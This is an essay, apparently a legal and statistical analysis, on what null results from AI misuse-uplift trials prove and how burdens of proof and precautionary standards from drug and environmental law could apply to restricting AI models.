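Hong and colleagues avoided this mistake. They took the internet group's success rate from the data but chose the effect sizes independently of the result. A smaller weakness in their calculation is that five successes among 76 people give only a rough estimate of the true rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 14%. Over that interval, the power to detect an odds ratio of 2 ranges from about 20% to 50%, so the 36% figure is also uncertain.

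### How much a bare null result proves

Suppose a judge learns only that a trial was null, and not how many people succeeded. Power determines how much that should change her mind. If the model has the effect the trial was looking for, the probability of a null result is one minus the power. If the model makes no difference, the probability is 95%, given the usual 5% cut-off. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

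likelihood ratio = (1 − power) / (1 − 0.05)

The judge multiplies her earlier odds of uplift by this ratio. With 36% power, the ratio is 0.64 divided by 0.95, or about 0.67. If she started with even odds, they become 0.67 to 1, a probability of 40%. With 90% power, the ratio is about 0.11 and the probability falls to about 10%.

| Power | Likelihood ratio of a null result | Probability of uplift, starting from 50% | Probability of uplift, starting from 80% |
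|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 0.80 | 44% | 76% |
| 36% | 0.67 | 40% | 73% |
| 73% | 0.28 | 22% | 53% |
| 80% | 0.21 | 17% | 46% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 10% | 30% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 5% | 17% |

A null result from a weak trial is therefore some evidence against uplift, but very little. A judge who started at 50% and learned of a null result at 36% power would put the probability of no uplift at about 60%. She would find against a state that had to prove uplift by a preponderance of the evidence. She would also find against a developer who had to prove its absence by clear and convincing evidence, because 60% is at the bottom of the range the E.D.N.Y. judges gave for that standard.

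The formula also gives the power a trial needs for a null result to produce a given level of confidence. To raise the probability of no uplift from 50% to 75%, a null result needs a likelihood ratio of one third, which requires a power of about 68%. Raising it from 50% to 90% requires about 89% power. If the judge started out 80% sure that the model helps, the trial would need about 92% power for a null result to make her 75% sure that it doesn't.

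These figures compare only two possibilities, an effect of one chosen size and no effect. A null result that is good evidence against a tripling may be weak evidence against a 50% increase.

A judge who sees the actual counts can draw a much better inference than one who knows only that the result was null, because null results can point in opposite directions. With five successes in the internet group, the Active Site trial would have been null with any number of successes up to 12 in the model group. Twelve successes against five gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.06, but that result is over four times as likely if the models double the odds of success as if they have no effect. A judge who started at even odds between those two possibilities, and learned only that the result was null, should end up 40% sure of the doubling. Seeing twelve against five should leave her about 82% sure,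 and seeing the real result, four against five, about 30% sure. These last two figures take the total number of successes as given.

So the Active Site trial is better evidence against a doubling of the odds than its power alone suggests, at least for the core sequence. This doesn't extend to the cell-culture task, where people with the models did better but the difference was not statistically significant.

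### A margin fixed in advance

In an ordinary trial, researchers start by assuming that the model makes no difference and look for evidence against that assumption. In a trial designed to show safety, they instead choose a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, and start by assuming that the true effect is at least that large. They conclude that meaningful uplift is absent only if the data contradict this assumption, which in practice means that the whole confidence interval lies below the margin.

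Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test when only one direction matters, such as whether a new drug is much worse than an old one. An equivalence test checks both directions, so the confidence interval must lie between a lower and an upper margin. Uplift studies usually need the one-sided version, because the concern is that a model makes attackers more competent.

With this reversal, a small sample hurts the developer instead of helping. The wide interval it produces tends to include zero effect in an ordinary trial, which suits the developer, but in a non-inferiority trial it tends to include the margin, and the developer fails. The limit on false positives also protects the public, because a false positive in a non-inferiority trial means declaring a dangerous model safe.

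Drug regulators have used this method on a similar problem. In 2007 a combined analysis of earlier studies suggested that the diabetes drug Avandia increased the risk of heart attacks. The following year, FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) recommended that companies show that new diabetes drugs do not raise cardiovascular risk too much. It worked in two stages:

- Before applying for approval, a company had to show that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio was below 1.8.
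- If the interval still included 1.3, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to bring the upper end below 1.3.

The guidance was not binding, and it considered the estimated ratio as well as the upper limit. An estimate of 1.5 would not have reassured the agency even if the interval ended below 1.8. *Current perspectives on cardiovascular outcome trials in diabetes*, a review of these trials, includes a diagram that puts "underpowered" results in a separate category from non-inferior ones. Finding no harm was not enough for a drug to pass if its interval was wide.

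No agency applies these limits to AI models, but they show how far the published trials are from proving absence.

| Result | 95% interval for the risk ratio | Excludes 1.8? | Excludes 1.3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos pilot | 0.45 to 20 | No | No |
| Invented trial, 16 against 10 | 0.76 to 3.35 | No | No |
| Active Site, core sequence | 0.24 to 2.62 | No | No |
| Active Site, cell culture | 0.97 to 1.62 | Yes | No |
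| 1,100 against 1,000, in groups of 10,000 | 1.01 to 1.19 | Yes | Yes |

The last row shows a statistically significant uplift that still passes both limits. A trial of that size can show that a model helps, but too little to matter. The core sequence is the opposite case, because it shows no sign of uplift but doesn't prove that uplift is absent.

If the true success rate were 6.6% in both groups, a trial would need about 640 people per group for an 80% chance of excluding a ratio of 1.8. Excluding a ratio of 1.3 would take about 3,200 per group.

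Hong and colleagues ran a superiority trial, which is designed to detect a benefit, and they set no margin below which they would treat uplift as absent. They argue that their pooled estimate for a typical task likely rules out effects larger than 2.62-fold, and that this gives policy debates a factual starting point. That is a reasonable use of the result, but a developer could not use it to prove safety by declaring afterwards that only a tripling would have mattered, because someone who chooses the margin after seeing the interval can always choose one that passes.

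### Ratios and percentage points

The cell-culture result passes the 1.8 limit, but this rules out almost nothing, because so many people succeeded without a model that the ratio of success rates could not have exceeded 1.81. The odds ratio has no such ceiling, and its interval for the same task runs from about 0.9 to 3.5.

On the core sequence, measuring uplift in percentage points rather than as a ratio favors the developer. The difference between the groups was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −10 to +7. The post for METR gives 15 points as an example of a larger uplift that future trials might find, and Amazon's threshold for material uplift was 10% of a measure's range. The interval excludes both, even though nine successes are too few to rule out a doubling.

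Neither scale is always right. Percentage points are closer to what a regulator cares about, the number of extra attacks. But a margin in points, like Amazon's, can be far too wide when success is rare. If 1,000 people attempted the core sequence, a gain of seven points would mean 70 more successes. A developer who relies on a margin of 10 points should have to explain why 100 more successes would be acceptable.

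In its general advice on non-inferiority trials, FDA tells companies how to choose a margin when they test whether a drug works, but makes no recommendations about using such trials to test safety. Someone has to make a non-statistical decision about how much added danger is tolerable.

### Careless trials look safe

Carelessness in running a trial can favor the developer when the trial is meant to show that a model provides no uplift. Suppose that 10% of people succeed with the internet and 16% with a model, but half of the internet group secretly uses the model. The internet group's success rate rises to 13%, and the ratio falls from 1.6 to about 1.2. This would hide a real effect, which counts against the side trying to prove uplift in an ordinary trial but helps the developer in a trial of absence. The developer may also be running the trial.

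A null result can also mean that the volunteers did not know how to use the model. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often scored higher than novices who had the models' help, so the novices were not getting all the help available. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have let the model diagnose the problem. Real attackers could learn to use the model well, or could use better tools that someone else has built around it.

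Researchers could check whether a trial can detect uplift by adding a third group with help that ought to work, such as a human tutor. If the tutored group did no better than the internet group, the task was probably too hard, or the trial too short, for any help to make a measurable difference. A null result for the model group would be far more convincing if the tutored group did much better than the internet group. None of the larger published trials included such a group.

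### When nobody succeeds

Developers sometimes report that nobody in a trial completed a dangerous task. If none of *n* people succeeds, the rule of three gives an upper 95% confidence limit of about 3/*n* on the true success rate.

The rule estimates how high the true success rate could be before a run of failures would be surprising. If each person has a probability *p* of success, the probability that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The approximation is good for groups of 30 or more but too high for very small ones.

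If none of the 77 people with models in the Active Site trial had completed the core sequence, the true rate could still have been as high as 3.9%. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview, none of the written plans was fully viable, but even if all 33 participants had used the model, that result would fit a true rate of up to about 9%. With ten participants and no successes, the exact upper limit is 26%. To show that fewer than one person in 1,000 would succeed, a trial would need about 3,000 people, all of whom failed.

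If at most 3.9% of people succeed with the model, it can't add more than 3.9 percentage points to the success rate. But this limit doesn't restrict the ratio between the success rates with and without the model, because the rate without it might be a hundred times lower. The rule also applies only if the participants resemble the people of concern, and the failure of 77 undergraduates is weak evidence about how a trained biologist would do.

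### Null studies in the Bendectin cases

Courts have had to decide what null studies prove. In the Bendectin litigation, the families' experts argued that Merrell Dow's null studies could have missed a real effect.

Juries and judges reacted differently to this dispute. The Federal Judicial Center's guide to epidemiology contrasts two cases from Washington, D.C. In *Oxendine v. Merrell Dow* (1986), the local appeals court reinstated a jury's award of $750,000 to the plaintiff. In *Richardson v. Richardson-Merrell* (1988), the federal appeals court upheld a judgment for the company, although the jury had found for the family. Both families relied on the same expert, the pharmacologist Alan Done.

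Done was also the expert in *DeLuca v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1990). According to Munson's summary, Done used the same data as other experts but reported relative risks and confidence intervals without emphasizing statistical significance. The trial judge excluded his testimony and ruled for the company. The Third Circuit reversed. It did not accept that the published studies' lack of significance settled the matter, and it treated the choice of significance level as partly a legal question about which errors courts should tolerate.

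The family still lost. The trial court ruled for Merrell Dow again in *DeLuca by DeLuca v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1992), and the Third Circuit affirmed in 1993. Done's statistical approach was defensible in principle, but it could not make up for weak data.

In *Turpin*, the Sixth Circuit distinguished the two findings most clearly. It thought that Merrell Dow had overstated what its studies showed, because Bendectin might cause birth defects even though the studies had not detected a significant association. It still ruled for the company, which didn't have to prove that Bendectin was safe, because the family had not produced enough evidence that the drug caused birth defects.

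An AI developer could cite *Turpin* in a lawsuit brought by a victim, who would have the same burden of proof as the Bendectin families. The case would be much less useful if the developer had to show that its model's risks were acceptable, because the court's doubts about null studies would then count against the developer.

The Bendectin studies were also far stronger evidence than any uplift trial, because they covered many more people and could be combined. Combining studies narrows the confidence interval, so several small null results can together rule out an effect that none of them could rule out alone. If five trials like Active Site's each gave four successes against five, the combined interval for the risk ratio would run from about 0.45 to 1.40, which excludes 1.8. Ten such trials would lower the upper end to about 1.2, which also excludes 1.3.

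Combining trials works only if they measure the same thing and share no serious bias. If the volunteers in all ten trials used the models badly, the combined result would be precise but wrong. Combining trials can also hide an effect on one particular outcome. A drug might cause one rare defect without noticeably changing the total number of birth defects, and a model might help greatly with one step of an attack while making little difference on average. Researchers would also have to publish every trial, since a company that released only its null results could produce a narrow interval around the wrong answer.

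AI models also change faster than researchers can repeat trials. Bendectin's ingredients stayed the same across studies for years at a time. According to METR, companies released four new frontier models during the eight weeks of the Active Site trial. A developer who combined five years of uplift trials would mostly be measuring models no longer in use.

### Reporting what a trial could have found

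A court can judge a null result only if the company reports enough about the trial. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. It mainly covers benchmarks, in which a model answers questions by itself, but an appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift studies. There, STREAM recommends that companies make clear what a study does and doesn't have enough power to show, especially when the sample is small.

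Two of the main requirements would also help with null results. Companies should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and what evidence would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must say whether they registered these conditions beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. A company that had registered them would find it much harder to change its margin after seeing the data.

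The standard's sample text gives an example of such a commitment. An imaginary company will move its model to a higher risk level if the model meets at least three of five conditions, one of which is a novice uplift of at least 30 percentage points. Thirty points would be a poor margin for proving absence, because a model that raised success on the core sequence fivefold, from 6.6% to 35%, would fall short of it.

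McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM concerns the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test. A company could run a trial with ten people, admit that the trial had almost no power, and still comply fully with STREAM. The admission would still be useful to a court, because the company could not easily claim later that the trial had shown the model to be safe.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers say in the abstract whether they are testing for superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence. It also recommends that they record the smallest effect their trial could detect and the smallest that would matter in practice, and consider an equivalence test if they expect little or no effect. The abstract of the Active Site paper would have benefited from naming the type of test. Hong and colleagues conclude there that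 the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. A scientist may read this as a result for the trial's 153 participants, but a developer's lawyer could quote it as a finding that the models can't substantially help novices. The paper itself is more careful, and warns that the small number of successes limits what the trial can show.

### "No one can prove a negative"

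Developers may object that any duty to show the absence of uplift is impossible to meet. This is true in the sense that no trial can show that an effect is exactly zero, because every confidence interval has some width.

But with a margin, a trial does not have to prove that the effect is exactly zero. Drug companies faced the same objection with diabetes drugs and ran the trials anyway. Mezher (2020) reported in *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs* that by 2020 those trials had not found the increase in risk that prompted the policy. FDA then withdrew the 2008 guidance, which Pink Sheet's *Type 2 Diabetes Drugs Can Skip Cardiovascular Outcome Trials* called controversial, and proposed broader safety testing in its place. This history gives some support to both sides, because companies were able to prove the negative, but after more than a decade the agency decided that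 it no longer needed to demand that proof from every new drug.

A more serious version of the objection is that misuse has no fixed boundaries. A heart attack is a defined event, whereas people could misuse a model in countless ways, some involving tools that don't exist yet. A trial that ruled out a doubling of success on three laboratory tasks would not show that the model is useless for planning an attack or for work with a different pathogen. Adding participants would not solve this, because the trial did not test those uses.

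The solution is to limit the claim to something a developer can prove, such as that a specific model, with specific safeguards, does not double novices' success on a specific set of tasks. Experts can separately use other evidence to debate whether those tasks are a good enough stand-in for the real danger. The METR post takes a similar view of the Active Site trial. The trial's surprising result led several people to lower their estimates of risk somewhat, but the post argues that policymakers can't rely on trials alone because they may underestimate what models can do in the real world.

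The burden of proof also affects which trials companies choose to run. If a developer wins whenever uplift remains unproven, it has little reason to pay for a large trial, since a small one costs less and will probably give a null result. If the developer instead had to rule out uplift above a set margin, a small trial would probably fail to do so, and a large one would be worth the money.

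## Precautionary standards and the "cannot rule out" test

A precautionary standard allows or requires action against a danger before anyone has proved the danger is real. The best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which representatives of 178 nations signed in 1992. Percival writes in *Who's Afraid of the Precautionary Principle?* that, under the declaration, a lack of scientific certainty should not stop states from taking cost-effective measures against environmental risks.

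AI companies have developed their own version of a precautionary standard. When a company's tests don't settle whether a model has a dangerous capability, the company may announce that it "cannot rule out" the capability and add safeguards as if the model had it.

### Permission, duty and a shifted burden

Precautionary rules differ in strength. The weakest lets a regulator act under uncertainty. A stronger one requires the regulator to act once the evidence reaches some level short of proof. The strongest shifts the burden of proof to the developer, so a product stays restricted until its developer shows it is safe enough.

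Laws don't usually express these rules in terms of confidence intervals, but each can be put that way. Suppose a regulator is worried about any model that raises novices' success rate by at least half, which is a risk ratio of 1.5. If she has permission to act, she might restrict a model whenever the estimated ratio is above 1.5, even if chance could explain the result. If she has a duty to act, she might have to restrict it whenever the upper limit of the interval is above 1.5. If the burden is on the developer, the restriction applies from the start and ends only when a trial brings the upper limit below 1.5.

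| Evidence | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Significant? | Estimate above 1.5? | Upper limit above 1.5? | Restricted if the developer has the burden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trial | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Invented trial, 16 against 10 | 1.6 (0.76 to 3.35) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same rates, 500 people per group | 1.6 (1.15 to 2.23) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Active Site, core sequence | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
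| Active Site, cell culture | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1,100 against 1,000, in groups of 10,000 | 1.10 (1.01 to 1.19) | Yes | No | No | No |

In the last row, the uplift is statistically significant, but none of the precautionary rules would restrict the model. On the core sequence, people with the models did slightly worse than people without them, yet the two stricter rules would restrict the models because so few people succeeded.

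The last two columns differ only when there is no trial. Under the upper-limit rule, a developer can avoid a restriction by never running a trial, while a developer that bears the burden of proof must run one to escape the restriction.

### Leaded gasoline

The leading American case on when regulators may act as a precaution is the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". EPA found that leaded gasoline posed "a significant risk of harm", especially to city children, and ordered refiners to reduce the lead in stages over five years. Companies that made the additives argued that EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least show that harm was probable.

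Such proof was hard to get. People also took in lead from food, and some children ate old paint. Lead was so widespread that researchers could not find a valid control group, and giving people large doses as an experiment would have been unethical.

The court ruled for EPA by five votes to four. It reasoned that danger depends on both probability and severity, so "a lesser risk of a greater harm" can endanger the public. When a statute is precautionary and the evidence is on the frontiers of science, the court would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect". But it required a rational explanation and said EPA could not act on "hunches or wild guesses".

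One of the companies also argued that lead from gasoline had to be dangerous by itself for EPA to regulate it. The court disagreed and let EPA consider it together with lead from every other source, as long as gasoline's contribution was significant. Under a similar statute, a regulator could consider the combined danger of an AI model and other tools, not only the model's uplift.

In a footnote, the court wrote that scientists accept a fact only when the probability of error is below 5%, so that "scientific fact is at least 95% certain", while civil courts need only 51%. This is a common misreading of a p-value, but the court's conclusion doesn't depend on it, because an agency can have good reason to act on a result that is not statistically significant. In 1977 Congress made the precaution explicit by changing the statute's wording to "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger".

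### Benzene and significant risk

The U.S. Supreme Court was less receptive to precaution in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Heavy exposure was known to cause leukemia, but OSHA had no direct evidence of cases at 10 parts per million. As a policy, OSHA presumed that no level of a carcinogen was safe and set the lowest feasible limit, unless someone clearly proved that a level was safe.

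The Court struck down the new limit. Four justices concluded that the statute required OSHA to find a "significant risk" before setting a standard, and that OSHA could not avoid this requirement by making industry prove safety. Congress had put that burden on manufacturers in some other laws, such as the one on pesticides, but not in this one.

Three of the four added that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that a significant risk existed. This applies the preponderance standard to whether the risk is significant, so the risk itself can be small. In their example, a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might well act on a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapor. The three did not require anything close to scientific certainty, and would let OSHA make cautious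 assumptions that reputable scientists supported.

OSHA might have met that test with its opponents' figures. An industry witness estimated that the existing limit would cause at most two deaths among 30,000 workers every six years. Over a 45-year career, that is about one in 2,000, or half the risk in the justices' example. OSHA declined to rely on the estimate. It estimated the risk itself before adopting the limit of 1 part per million again in 1987.

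Environmental Law Reporter's *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Tyson* summarizes a later case about ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilize equipment. The court accepted that individual studies may have been flawed but upheld OSHA's finding of significant risk because the evidence as a whole supported it. A regulator could combine several small uplift trials in the same way, provided they did not all share the same flaw.

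Winters (2013) argues in *False Certainty* against courts' insistence on numbers, because the resulting figures look objective but come from a messy, subjective process, and because demanding them may force agencies to contradict precautionary laws. The Active Site trial illustrates the first point. The probability that the models at least double success is 6% for the core sequence, based on the counts alone, and 13% for a typical task. But OSHA's refusal to use a rough estimate made its rule harder to defend. A regulator could report both percentages and explain which task the regulator considers closer to the real danger.

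### Predictions and deference

A court reviewing a precautionary rule also has to decide how far to trust the agency's predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (1983), the Supreme Court voted 8–0 to uphold the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that permanently stored nuclear waste would release nothing harmful into the environment. The Court said a reviewing court should be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science" (quoted in Ballotpedia's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc*).

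Deference to an agency is different from precaution. The assumption in *Baltimore Gas* made nuclear plants easier to license, although the Court noted that the Commission had been cautious in other estimates. An agency that predicted no dangerous uplift from a model could ask for as much deference as one that predicted a lot of dangerous uplift.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that federal judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. This ended a 40-year-old doctrine under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. *Ethyl* is older than that doctrine, but in it the D.C. Circuit gave "great deference" to EPA's reading of "will endanger". A court today should not defer in that way, but it might still reach the same result, because the D.C. Circuit also said it thought EPA's reading was correct.

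In *Loper Bright*, the Court said that review of agencies' factual findings and policy judgments remains deferential. The following year, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, it relied on *Baltimore Gas* in telling judges to defer to agencies' predictions. Suppose Congress let an agency restrict models that pose a "significant risk" of misuse. A judge would decide independently whether those words can cover a 13% chance that a model doubles novices' success, but would defer more to the agency on whether 13% was a sound estimate. State courts reviewing state agencies follow their own rules.

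### Hypothetical risk in the European Union

In a February 2000 communication, the European Commission said that precaution becomes relevant when a scientific evaluation has identified a possible danger but cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. Officials should then choose a measure in proportion to the protection they want, treat similar cases consistently, and weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting and of waiting. They should also review the measure as the science develops, and may assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence. The company has that responsibility if its product needs approval before sale. For other products, the Commission said this should be decided case by case.

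The main court decision is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). The EU had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. It feared that bacteria would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to people. The EU's own scientific committee did not think the drug posed an immediate risk to public health.

The Court of First Instance upheld the ban. It ruled that officials did not have to wait for conclusive evidence and could depart from their committee's advice if they gave scientific reasons of similar weight. But they could not rely on a purely hypothetical risk or on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". The data available at the time had to support the risk adequately.

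If the Commission restricted an AI model solely because the interval from the invented trial extends to 3.35, the restriction would be vulnerable to challenge under *Pfizer*. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could also cite large gains on biology problems or warnings from experts who had tested the model.

### How developers use the test

Anthropic applied the "cannot rule out" test in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3. These safeguards include tighter security for the model and measures to stop it from helping people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional". It had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold for the safeguards, but it could not clearly rule this out as it had for earlier models. Its evidence included the small trial in which people planned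 how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants who used Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic also cited general improvements in the model's knowledge of such weapons.

In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run software for a user, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI defined High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. The decision therefore cannot have rested on a trial that clearly showed uplift. OpenAI mainly cited tests of the model's biological knowledge and problem-solving, and assessments by outside experts.

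In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity risk, the highest in its framework, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. Under the 2025 version of the framework, the Critical level covers models that can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems without human help, an ability that an uplift trial can't test. OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 and then released the model in stages. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

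In its June 2026 *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. The two statements are compatible because a model can help capable people a great deal without enabling them to make a new kind of weapon. A statistically significant trial result would not settle whether a model had crossed such a threshold, since people can improve their plans without producing a viable one, as in Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview.

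Amazon's rule, by contrast, requires a statistically significant result and a gain of a set size before it counts uplift as material. Given the same hypothetical trial, Amazon would find no material uplift, while a company using the "cannot rule out" test could add safeguards.

The "cannot rule out" wording would also make a company's framework easier to enforce under SB 53. If the company promised safeguards unless it could rule out uplift, an attorney general would only have to prove that the company had not ruled it out. A victim might cite a "cannot rule out" statement to show that misuse was foreseeable, although the statement doesn't admit that the model gives uplift. Companies may therefore hesitate to make such statements, which would be bad for safety.

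### When a missed danger costs nine times as much

The error-cost formula gives the probability of danger that a precautionary regulator needs before restricting a model. Suppose a restriction costs $10 million whether or not the model is dangerous, and prevents a $100 million loss if the model at least doubles attackers' success. Restricting a safe model then wastes $10 million. Failing to restrict a dangerous one costs $90 million more than restricting it would have, which is nine times as much, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

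The pooled estimate for a typical task in the Active Site trial gives a 13% probability of at least a doubling. The expected loss from leaving the model unrestricted is then $13 million, so the regulator should spend the $10 million to restrict it. The counts for the core sequence give a probability of 6% and an expected loss of $6 million, so she should not spend the money. Under a preponderance standard, she would not restrict the model in either case.

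A regulator who follows the upper-limit rule restricts every model whose 95% interval reaches 2. With a flat prior, there is a 2.5% chance that the true ratio lies above that interval, so she is acting as if a missed danger were 39 times as bad as a false alarm. If she considers it nine times as bad, she should use the upper end of an 80% interval instead. That is about 2.1 for the typical task and 1.7 for the core sequence, so she would reach the same decisions as before.

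A ratio of nine to one may be far too low when the possible harm is a pandemic. At 99 to one, the threshold falls to 1%, and the core-sequence result would also justify the restriction. But a probability that small depends heavily on the prior and the statistical model, so the regulator would be relying on the estimate in the range where it is least reliable.

### Does weak evidence always lead to restriction?

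The main objection to the "cannot rule out" test is that a small enough trial can never rule anything out. If one of ten people succeeds with a model and one of ten succeeds without it, the confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from about 0.07 to 14. If 100 of 1,000 succeed in each group, it runs from 0.77 to 1.30. The estimated effect is zero in both trials, but a regulator that restricts a model whenever the interval extends above 1.5 would restrict this one after the first trial and not after the second. At these success rates, a trial needs about 420 people per group to bring the top of the interval below 1.5. Of the trials in the earlier table, only Amazon's had that many people in total.

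Four Supreme Court justices had a similar worry in the Benzene case. Under OSHA's policy, a lack of evidence that a low dose was safe could justify strict limits on any proven carcinogen, and a government list named 2,415 suspected workplace carcinogens. The justices thought the policy could impose "enormous costs" for little benefit.

The objection succeeds against a rule based only on the upper limit, but it is much weaker against one based on probability and consequences, because a tiny trial barely changes the regulator's beliefs. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 5% chance that a model doubles success from 10% to 20%, and a 95% chance that it does nothing. One success in each group of ten would lower the 5% to about 3.5%, which is below her threshold of 10%, so she would not restrict the model. If she had started at 20%, because of worrying expert reports, say, she would end at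 about 15% and restrict it. Her other evidence would decide whether she restricts the model, and she could not use the weakness of the trial as a reason to do so. *Pfizer* requires something similar when it rejects conjecture.

A regulator can also match the measure to the evidence. If a filter costs $1 million and would prevent the same $100 million loss, she needs a 1% probability of danger to justify it. If withholding the model costs $60 million, she needs 60%. The 6% from the core sequence would justify the filter but not the $10 million restriction. Courts have approved measures of this kind. In *Ethyl*, EPA reduced lead gradually instead of banning it. The D.C. Circuit also cited *Reserve Mining* (1975), in which a company was dumping waste with asbestos-like fibers into Lake Superior. The appeals court in that case called the theory that swallowing the fibers caused cancer "acceptable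 but unproved" and gave the company a reasonable time to stop.

Provisional measures can become permanent if nobody has to review them. Anthropic applied provisional safeguards to Claude Opus 4 but released later models, including Claude Opus 4.5, under the same level of safeguards. That may have been justified, since the later models were more capable. A law could make each restriction expire on a set date unless new evidence supports renewing it. Gupta and colleagues distinguish preliminary screening signals from confirmed findings of risk. A regulator could allow temporary safeguards in response to preliminary signals, and lasting ones only after confirmed findings.

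Another response is to require the developer to do more testing. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency*, the D.C. Circuit held that EPA could order companies to test a chemical if it had a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting an unreasonable risk. EPA could infer that people were exposed from how companies made and used the chemical, and the companies could rebut that inference with evidence that exposure was only speculative. This is a sensible standard for uplift. A pilot with three successes against one is too weak to prove that a model helps, but together with expert warnings it could justify an order for a larger trial. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than a fifth of the cost of the restriction in the example above.

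Testing can also continue after release. Three of the justices in the Benzene case suggested that OSHA could set a limit on imperfect evidence and require medical checks for workers exposed below it, then lower the limit if problems appeared. An AI developer could similarly monitor how people use a model and tighten its filters if users get more help than expected from the trial. This works poorly for a model whose weights the developer has published, because anyone can run a copy without monitoring and the developer cannot recall the copies.

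Finally, a regulator can fix the margin before the trial. The developer then knows how many people it has to recruit, and the regulator can't demand a lower margin after seeing a reassuring result. Small companies that can't afford a large trial might still need to share one.

### The cost of unnecessary restriction

*SB 53* (2025), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the *International AI Safety Report*'s warning that early measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", but that delay could leave society unprepared. California chose to require disclosure, which costs developers much less than a ban would and gives regulators more evidence for later decisions.

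Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote in the Benzene case that "Perfect safety is a chimera", and stronger restrictions can affect people who pose no threat. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses may also block vaccine researchers. A rule that requires a trial with hundreds of participants favors the largest companies and delays useful models. Because of these effects, a regulator should require a higher probability of danger before imposing such restrictions.

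Users may also switch to something worse. Before EPA could prohibit a fuel additive under the provision in *Ethyl*, it had to find that the likely replacement would not be equally dangerous. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court overturned most of a ban on asbestos products, finding that EPA had not adequately considered less burdensome measures or the dangers of substitutes. That decision had a downside too, because some asbestos products stayed legal until EPA issued a new ban in 2024.

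Attackers who lose access to one AI model can try another. If 16% succeed with the restricted model, 15% with a freely available rival and 10% with only the internet, the restricted model adds six percentage points over the internet, but restricting it lowers attackers' success by only one. A trial that compares one model with the internet can't measure this smaller effect unless researchers add a group that uses the best model that would remain available.
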